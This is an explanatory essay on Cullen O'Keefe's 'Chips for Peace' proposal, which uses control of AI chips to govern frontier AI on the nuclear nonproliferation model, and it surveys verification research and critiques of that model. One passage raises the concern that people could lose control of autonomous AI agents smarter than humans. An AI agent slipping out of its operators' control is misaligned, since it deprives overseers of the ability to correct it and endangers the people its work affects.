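# Chips for Peace: Cullen O'Keefe's Proposal for Governing Frontier AI

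## What was Atoms for Peace, and why apply it to AI chips?

Chips for Peace is a proposed international agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, set it out in *Chips for Peace*, an essay published in the online publication Lawfare on July 10, 2024. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and act together to keep dangerous systems from spreading to nonmembers. Their leverage would come from AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train and run these systems. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain and could refuse to sell to states that stay outside the agreement or break its rules.

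O'Keefe took the name, and much of the structure, from American nuclear policy of the 1950s.

### Eisenhower's offer

On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower gave the UN General Assembly the speech that became known as *Atoms for Peace*. He began by describing the danger of nuclear weapons. The United States had set off 42 test explosions, and its newer atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. The Soviet Union had tested several devices, at least one of them thermonuclear. Eisenhower expected the knowledge of how to build such weapons to eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others", and he warned that even a vast superiority in weapons could not by itself prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

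Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would contribute uranium and fissionable material (which fuels both reactors and bombs) from their own stockpiles. A new international atomic energy agency under the United Nations would store and guard the contributions. Its more important job would be to put them to peaceful use. Experts would apply atomic energy to agriculture, medicine and, above all, providing electricity in parts of the world that lacked it. Each contribution would support this work and leave less material available for warheads.

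In his 1953 speech, Eisenhower asked very little of the countries that would receive nuclear assistance. He did not demand that they give up nuclear weapons, and he saw it as an advantage that the plan could start small, without a complete system of worldwide inspection. The bargain O'Keefe has in mind, assistance in exchange for restraint, came later, in the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1956 statute and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

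The United States was also in a weaker starting position with Atoms for Peace than the one O'Keefe describes for AI. O'Keefe says the speech drew on America's pioneering lead in nuclear technology, but Eisenhower told the Assembly that the American monopoly had ended several years before and that an advantage in quantity remained. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to make their offer earlier, while others still find it very hard to do without them.

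### An agency with two tasks

Creating the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took four years of negotiation. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American official who took part, considered the negotiations' success their most significant feature, according to *The Creation of the IAEA*, a University of Vienna history project. According to the IAEA, 81 nations unanimously approved its Statute in October 1956. The agency dates its creation to July 29, 1957, when Eisenhower ratified the Statute for the United States.

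Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and must ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The rest of the Statute combines these two tasks in one procedure. A member that wants to build a research reactor, for example, asks the agency for help in obtaining material, equipment or services. The Board of Governors considers the project's feasibility, its safety and the special needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves, the member signs an agreement promising not to use the help for military ends and accepting safeguards, which are the IAEA's inspections and accounting of nuclear material.

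Inspectors then have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. If they find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

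Because inspection was a condition of aid, a state that built a reactor with its own means owed the agency nothing under the Statute unless it asked for safeguards or had agreed to them in a deal with another state. The Statute also authorizes the IAEA to set safety standards to protect health, but these too apply only to the agency's own operations and those it assists, and elsewhere on request. Safety standards, assistance and checks against misuse correspond roughly to O'Keefe's three commitments, but in 1957 a state had to accept the IAEA's checks only if it wanted something in return.

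### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, which entered into force on March 5, 1970, went much further. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and treats every other party as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under the treaty text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produced without help, which closes the gap in the Statute.

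In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All parties agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those that can must help the others, with particular regard for developing areas. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Sharing nuclear technology was clearly dangerous, since training and equipment for a civilian program can also help a military one.

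The NPT provision most relevant to chips is a less famous paragraph of Article III. Every party agrees not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Exports therefore depend on inspection, and a state that refuses inspectors loses access to the goods. O'Keefe would like exporters of AI chips to do something similar, though he takes only "loose inspiration" from the NPT and the IAEA.

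The treaty also changed the IAEA's central task, which was originally to promote nuclear energy. According to *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, an article on the German news site heise online, that task became verification once the NPT had created the need for a supervisor. In 1995 the parties decided to keep the treaty in force indefinitely.

### Why chips?

A bargain of this kind needs something that suppliers can withhold. For nuclear technology, that was above all highly enriched uranium and the means of making it. The three main technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) makes the fullest case for choosing compute. O'Keefe is one of its eight primary authors.

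The argument rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips in data centers the size of several football fields. Amazon's cloud business had announced one cluster of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, before cooling and networking. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, and two people cannot use the same computing capacity at the same moment. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, very few companies make the chips. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

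Data and algorithms do badly on most of these counts. Much of the data that developers use is on the open internet. Once researchers publish an algorithm, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and removing the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, according to Sastry and colleagues.

A finished model is a set of numbers, called weights, that can be copied as easily as an algorithm. In early 2024, running a single copy took perhaps a few dozen chips. Advocates of compute governance therefore want controls to apply before and during training, when a developer still needs a very large number of chips in one place. This argument holds only for systems that need that much compute, and Sastry and colleagues concede that better hardware and algorithms will weaken it over time. Inspectors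 who find a data center would still need reports from its owner, or some technical means of verification, to learn what the owner computes there.

The same paper has an appendix comparing compute to uranium. Mining and enriching uranium is slow and expensive, as is fabricating chips and training models on them, and both processes end in something with safe and harmful uses. The paper describes the parallel as encouraging but inexact, partly because compute has so many more uses than enriched uranium. When asked on Lawfare's podcast why he prioritized chips over data and algorithms, O'Keefe declined to say that chips matter more; he thinks they are "by far the most regulatable" of the three.

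### Where the ideas came from

The law professor Kevin Frazier interviewed O'Keefe for that podcast, which appeared on July 26, 2024, two weeks after the essay. In Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024), *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, O'Keefe calls his piece "not entirely novel" and describes it as a collection of ideas that had been circulating for some time. Most of those ideas are easy to trace.

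O'Keefe's concern with sharing goes back to *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that AI companies sign a binding pledge to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extreme, for instance above 1 percent of the world's economic output. O'Keefe and his colleagues worried that a handful of companies might capture most of the gains from AI, and that poorer countries might lose the advantage of cheap labor, which other countries had used to industrialize. Signing was voluntary, and the pledge would cost a company little unless its profits became that large. Under Chips for Peace, states have the duty to share, and it begins when they become members.

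The nuclear model had also been applied to AI before O'Keefe's proposal. On May 22, 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for a body like the IAEA to oversee the most capable AI projects, in a post titled *Governance of Superintelligence*. Two academic papers that summer examined what international institutions might do. One of them, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), described four possible bodies. One body would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, possibly by inspecting large data centers, much as IAEA safeguards involve inspecting nuclear sites. Another, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would give countries access to advanced systems. The paper suggested that access to AI or to computing resources could be a reward for joining the regime, which is most of the bargain O'Keefe later proposed. Ho and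 colleagues were cautious about the idea, and doubted that a Collaborative could spread the benefits of general-purpose systems without also spreading dangerous capabilities.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organization that would certify states, rather than companies, as meeting minimum standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could add controls on exports of chips and other inputs to those states. A state might have to write both kinds of restriction into its laws to keep its own certificate. A government that declined to enforce them would then lose market access, so enforcement would no longer depend on each government's willingness to confront others. National regulators, rather than an international inspectorate, would deal with the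 companies. O'Keefe kept this division of labor, but his whole agreement relies on export controls on chips, which Trager and colleagues treat as an addition.

These papers are less independent of one another than they may seem. Robert Trager is an author of all three papers from 2023 and 2024, several other names recur, and some of the authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. O'Keefe had also worked at OpenAI, as he discloses in his essay. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the ideas are right, though it is good evidence that they were circulating widely among a fairly small group of people. O'Keefe's contribution was to combine these ideas and propose starting with the United States and the democratic allies that already coordinate their export controls.

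### Three problems and three commitments

O'Keefe builds the package from three problems, which he calls grand challenges.

O'Keefe thought AI could cause catastrophes through misuse or accidents. His main example of misuse was that a future model might help someone make and use a dangerous pathogen. He granted that the models of the time were of little help. When testers at the research organization RAND tried to plan a simulated attack with AI assistants, they got answers that were inconsistent, wrong, or already available online. But he worried that later models could talk an attacker through practical difficulties as they arose, replacing the hands-on skill that written instructions do not convey.

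That evidence is now dated, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues found that help from models about a year older than Opus 5.5 did not significantly affect whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

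The accidents that concerned O'Keefe involved AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. He described general-purpose agents as a hypothesis in 2024; companies now sell them. He worried that people might lose control of an agent running something important, and he saw no guarantee that existing methods of control would work on agents smarter than humans. He therefore proposed a commitment to safety regulation, under which each state holds frontier developers in its territory to common standards. He thought the risks justified planning in 2024, but intervention only if further evidence confirmed them.

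The second problem is unequal prosperity. On the podcast, O'Keefe compared AI to a utility because training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while serving one more customer costs very little. Such industries tend to end up with few firms. AI that is good at writing software might also help develop its successors faster, widening the leaders' advantage. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, most people would not own enough to live on without a wage, and countries without leading AI companies would have little to tax. The proposed answer is benefit-sharing, which O'Keefe regards as both a moral duty and a way for Washington to compete with China's development aid.

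Governments also face a coordination problem. If one regulates strictly, capital and talent may move to a country with looser rules, and a catastrophe there could harm everyone. To address this, O'Keefe proposes nonproliferation, which means joint action to keep high-risk systems away from states outside the agreement.

This last pairing is looser than the other two because member states can also undercut one another, by enforcing the common rules leniently or favoring their own companies, and excluding outsiders doesn't prevent that. Preventing it depends on the shared safety standards and on whoever checks that members apply them. Benefit-sharing also has a second role, since O'Keefe also intends it to compensate states for the cost of regulating and for accepting limits on what they may build or buy.

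## What would member states promise, and who would check?

O'Keefe wrote the three commitments as an outline for governments to negotiate over. He gives each a clear purpose and some concrete tools, but leaves open many of the hardest choices, such as how much the richer members pay and what counts as breaking the rules.

### Safety regulation

The common safety standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, leaving other harms to national and local law. Even so, O'Keefe acknowledged on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that governments might use the standards as an excuse for protectionism.

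O'Keefe suggests testing models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would not cover models that lack them, and each state could treat those as it likes. For a model capable enough to threaten global security, clear rules would determine whether and how its developer may release it. O'Keefe expects that basic technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement will often be enough, but that some models will need tighter restrictions. To find the developers, governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing, and almost everyone else who works on AI would notice little.

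O'Keefe's proposal would release models from oversight if they score low on tests for dangerous capabilities, so it depends heavily on the reliability of those tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the evidence and finds the science immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also cites the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a good score does not prove that the model is dangerous. This argument gives O'Keefe's approach some support. But nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance, so a model could do badly on all the tests and still be dangerous in a way that no one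 thought to check.

Another difficulty is that a test before release comes after training, when a thief could already copy the weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers submit a risk assessment before any training run above a set amount of computation. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run as well. Computation is a cruder measure than capability, but a government can know it before training starts. The threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

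### Benefit-sharing

The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programs for other members, especially those in the Global South. O'Keefe suggests letting each recipient choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training for local people and institutions, or cash. On the podcast he said that data centers for running models can be much smaller than those for training them, so richer members could build some in recipient countries. Technical help might go toward making a model work well in the national language.

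O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead in defining these benefits. He gives no sums, no formula for contributions, and no method for deciding which states gain most.

O'Keefe's one condition is that a state must not be able to collect the benefits, leave the agreement and keep what it needs to build dangerous systems. Some benefits are much easier to withdraw than others. A supplier can cut off online access to a model within a day, but a data center in a member state, with its chips and a copy of the weights, would remain there after the state left.

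### Nonproliferation

Nonmembers could develop, acquire or use high-risk models only on terms that the members set jointly. O'Keefe lists three tools.

One is a set of security requirements to prevent the theft of model weights. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company had reached even the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs, but not the most capable states.

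O'Keefe calls the next tool, mechanisms built into the chips themselves, more speculative. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes three of them:

- **Location verification.** A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The delay gives the greatest possible distance between them, which can be enough to show that the chip is not in a prohibited country.
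- **Bandwidth limits.** The chip can communicate at high speed with only a certain number of others, so its owner cannot join thousands of them together to train a frontier model.
- **Offline licensing.** The chip runs on a license that its work gradually uses up. Without a new one, it slows down or stops.

Phones and game consoles already contain related technology, but its makers did not usually design it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as a government that wanted to break the rules.

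The remaining tool is export controls, which O'Keefe would extend from chips and chipmaking equipment to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. He thinks the whole agreement could initially look like a new version of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used COCOM to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing. O'Keefe would add procedures to restrain the more powerful members from acting alone.

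Starting Chips for Peace as a group of suppliers, as COCOM was, would fit badly with O'Keefe's hopes for benefit-sharing. The countries that are supposed to shape the benefits would be absent while the founders decided who could buy chips.

### Who writes the rules, and who enforces them?

Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would negotiate common standards, a central intergovernmental organization would publish them, and each state would write them into its own law. The international standards would not bind anyone directly. O'Keefe rejects a global regulator for now because he thinks nobody yet knows how to design one that states would trust to supervise their AI industries directly. He also expects governments to guard their sovereignty in this area.

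His model for this, besides the IAEA's safety standards, is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issues recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from other countries assess how well each government has implemented them. The FATF publicly lists countries with serious failings, and foreign banks then become more cautious about doing business with them. Being listed can be costly for a country even though the recommendations are not a treaty.

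Chips for Peace would have three ways of finding and correcting violations. Experts from the central organization would carry out inspections or evaluations, as at the IAEA. Members would review one another, as in the FATF. The most influential members, above all the United States, would use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. O'Keefe observes that existing regimes also rely on this kind of pressure, though often not openly. A state that still did not comply would risk being expelled and therefore losing access to frontier chips and software.

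The United States and its democratic allies in Europe and Asia would be the core members, because they can deny others AI hardware. Most other states could join if they accepted all of its commitments. O'Keefe does not decide whether membership should be limited to democracies, or what to do about China.

### One member's path

Suppose Belmora, a fictional middle-income country of 40 million people, wants to join. It has one large cloud company, and its government is proud of a local start-up that trains language models.

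Belmora qualifies in principle, since it is willing to accept all three commitments. O'Keefe does not specify who would approve the application, whether a founding member could veto it, or whether Belmora must have its laws in place before it receives any chips.

Belmora's parliament then enacts the common standards, appoints a regulator and requires the cloud company to report its largest customers. O'Keefe's design includes both national legislation and the monitoring of large computing users. Negotiators would have to settle the deadline, the amount of computing that triggers a report, and how far Belmora may adapt the standards.

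Belmora chooses three benefits from the menu: subsidized model access for its hospitals, a version of the model adapted to its main language, and a small inference data center. O'Keefe's proposal lets it make such a choice but doesn't specify the budget, the duration, or which state pays.

Three years later, reviewers from other member states find that the regulator let the start-up release a model before testing was complete, and that the cloud company failed to report a major customer. O'Keefe's design includes peer review but does not specify how often it happens, who selects the reviewers, or how bad a result must be to count as failure. American diplomats press Belmora to correct the problems, but it delays because the start-up employs a lot of people.

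Expulsion is the only formal penalty O'Keefe names. Gradual steps like the IAEA's would be useful, since members might hesitate to cut off a country's hospitals because of one badly supervised start-up. O'Keefe also doesn't say who would vote on expulsion, or whether an expelled state could appeal or return.

If the members expel Belmora, it immediately loses the subsidized access and can no longer buy frontier chips from them. The inference center keeps running unless its chips need a license that the members can refuse to renew. Belfield points out that AI chips become outdated within a few years, so losing new supplies would hurt more over time.

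Expulsion mainly threatens chip importers like Belmora. Expelling the Netherlands or Taiwan would damage the supply chain that gives the agreement its force, and expelling the United States would probably end the agreement. The sanction is therefore weakest against the countries with the most influence over frontier AI.

### Weaknesses that O'Keefe admits

O'Keefe does not discuss that imbalance, but he concedes a similar problem. His design works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them honestly. A government might commission, modify or build frontier systems itself for national security reasons, and persuading it to regulate its own projects would be harder than persuading it to regulate its companies. Even a government that builds nothing might regulate a national champion leniently.

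O'Keefe expects the central organization to need a sizable budget. Arms control bodies have persistently struggled for money, and he offers no funding mechanism. He also doesn't know whether members could monitor and enforce the agreement at a cost their citizens would accept. Nuclear inspection procedures took decades to develop, and large-scale computing will need different ones.

### Belfield's more detailed version

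Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, fills in several of these gaps by dividing the task between two institutions. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could be reassessed. This arrangement is closer to the link between the IAEA and the NPT than anything in O'Keefe's essay, and it makes clearer who decides when a country loses its supply of chips.

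His agency would also examine companies and data centers, whereas the organization Trager and colleagues propose would certify states. Belfield calls this a difference of degree. He expects on-site inspections to come last, after government AI safety institutes have tested models together and agreed on good practice. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips in the largest data centers for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. That would expose fewer trade secrets.

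The chip agreement would begin with a registry of who owns which advanced chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. Random audits and on-chip mechanisms would follow, and members would make exports conditional on safety regulation only after those were in place. Governments could therefore put off the most contentious decision for years while doing work that existing export controls need anyway.

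Belfield goes in the opposite direction from O'Keefe on government projects, exploring a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He compares it with purely private and purely national projects, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, second for security and last for feasibility. A joint project would give inspectors fewer developers to watch, but the agreement's leading members would own the most important system under review, which is the conflict of interest that worries O'Keefe.

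### Can anyone verify what chips are doing?

Verification research has moved quickly since O'Keefe's essay. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could draw on the last three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that such a government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

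An experiment from November 2026 illustrates that progress. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on permitted work then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among permitted work, the detector found all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

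The weak point is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's own hardware. In one test, about 90 seconds of training slipped into roughly half an hour of these calibration recordings made the detector completely miss one kind of hidden training. The detector raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, far from the scale of a frontier data center.

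Work on recording network traffic is at an earlier stage. The "secure gateway device" in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is a schematic design, and it would not help inspectors find data centers they don't know about.

Hidden data centers may be the hardest thing to check for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and the paper does not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. It considers only technical feasibility and leaves open who would run a monitoring system and what would happen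 after a violation.

Simpler checks are closer to use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge that governments could set up registries of chips and data centers in under a year. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list ten measures that could be introduced on a similar timescale, including location checks, audits of what cloud companies provide to customers, and requiring buyers to return randomly selected chips. They rate physical inspections as highly effective, but expensive and possible to fool. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme in which inspectors saw non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.

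Modest methods such as registries, audits and whistleblowers might be enough for an agreement among allies, where O'Keefe's reviewers would mostly check whether a national regulator does its job. If members distrusted one another, or a government hid its own project, reviewers would need the technical methods that are still in development.

### How close are the likely members?

The first commitment assumes that the core members can agree on common safety rules. The United States has moved away from federal rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and O'Keefe counted the order among America's strengths. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

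Two of those states have nonetheless passed AI laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but in September 2025 signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements. Neither law requires a model to pass a government test before release.

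The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what O'Keefe describes. Scholefield and colleagues note that it presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of Biden's. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

The broadest recent attempt at common ground among the likely members is the Paris Call of November 9, 2026. In its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers commit to having ways of shutting their models down, and to supporting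 independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". These promises cover part of O'Keefe's first commitment. The Call includes no duty to pay for benefits in poorer countries, no control on chips and no penalty for breaking a promise. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks means of enforcement.

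Published lists of the signatories differ. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl lists nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Of the seven economies that O'Keefe says hold important links in the AI chip supply chain, only Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed, even on Government.nl's longer list of countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and the United States did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

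## Can control of AI chips do what control of enriched uranium does?

Those seven economies matter because nobody can currently build a frontier AI chip without several of them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and its only major competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. By O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's total value.

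Judged by the number of suppliers, AI chips look easier to control than nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their nuclear trade rules, restricts many items that have both civilian and weapons uses. Belfield notes that each of those items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Controls would also leave nearly all of the chip trade unaffected, since only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Belfield also argues that new suppliers would find it hard to enter the market, because the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several companies still have near-monopolies and high profit margins despite attempts to compete with them.

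### Where the comparison breaks down

O'Keefe considers the many harmless uses of AI chips their most glaring difference from highly enriched uranium. Most nuclear power plants run on low-enriched uranium, so a country can generate nuclear power without the bomb-grade kind. A country without AI chips, however, would lose tools for its hospitals, banks and factories. Refusing to sell chips is therefore a stronger threat, but it also gives the country a stronger motive to find them elsewhere or make its own.

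Chips are also harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, highlights this as one of two limits that Sastry and colleagues concede in their comparison of compute with uranium. Border guards can detect uranium's radiation, though shielding can hide it, and inspectors can measure whether a container holds what its owner declared. A smuggler can carry chips in ordinary luggage, and an inspector who finds one learns little about what it has computed.

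The other limit of chip controls is that trained weights are easy to copy. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the uranium. Someone who downloads a published model faces no comparable obstacle, because the training is already done.

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. It does the processing and isn't used up, so a single smuggled chip can help train many models before it becomes obsolete. Physics also sets a minimum amount of highly enriched uranium for a bomb, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

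### The case against nuclear models

Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that differences of this kind make nuclear governance a bad model for AI altogether. They don't discuss O'Keefe's essay, but they criticize all proposals modeled on the IAEA or Atoms for Peace.

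The first objection to the comparison with uranium is that AI is a more general technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses across the whole economy, and many advanced models are at least partly open. Critics add that if AI makes it easier for countries to acquire weapons of mass destruction, so does having more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison with degrees is weak, since a PhD takes years and belongs to one person, while a model can advise thousands of people at once. O'Keefe can accept the rest of the objection, because his rules would cover only models with dangerous capabilities.

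Kahn and Horowitz's objection about excludability applies directly to O'Keefe's proposal. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get without them. They accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia still dominated their markets in mid-2025. But they consider this lead temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and partial, because slightly less advanced expertise is spreading quickly. Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. In their view, export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and the real question is how to use that time.

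They also argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, at least short of superintelligence. This partly supports O'Keefe's proposal, because keeping a rival a year behind would then bring some advantage every year. But the catastrophes he wants to prevent depend on a model's absolute capability. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is just as dangerous after better models appear.

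Kahn and Horowitz would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. But exclusion helps enforce aviation standards too, since a country can close its airspace to airlines from states that don't meet them.

### Does the analogy need to be close?

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics of this kind, and discusses O'Keefe as one of several writers who adapt the control of nuclear materials to AI hardware. Her central finding is that researchers use the comparison for purposes, such as borrowing concepts, that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states refrain from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.

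The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is also a warning. It failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Still, governments once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, and that precedent makes it easier to discuss ambitious ideas for AI.

This is a good defense of studying nuclear history and of using O'Keefe's essay as a source of ideas, but it doesn't justify nonproliferation, on which his whole agreement depends. Hatz distinguishes drawing lessons and ideas from history from directly transferring a nuclear policy, which requires close similarity. Withholding an essential input from states that refuse the rules comes very close to a direct transfer. If chips turn out to be unlike uranium, a warning from history can still be useful, but an export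 ban that outsiders can get around is not much use. Still, O'Keefe only needs withholding chips to work, even if they differ from uranium in other respects. The United States has been trying this with China since 2022.

### The record of the controls on China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022. In November 2023 it added a license requirement for companies headquartered in China, including their operations elsewhere. Some exporters appear to have misread or ignored this requirement, since the bureau was still explaining it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

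Estimates of chip smuggling differ. In 2024, Belfield wrote that most assessments found it relatively small. In 2025, Kahn and Horowitz cited reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the 2026 Super Micro indictment describes an elaborate scheme that included replica servers.

Belfield also judged that China was years, if not decades, from making such chips independently. O'Keefe concedes that Chinese success would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined it. So far, the behavior of Chinese AI companies supports Belfield's judgment. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was reportedly seeking more Nvidia Blackwell chips for its next model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). It would have little reason to seek them if it had an adequate Chinese substitute.

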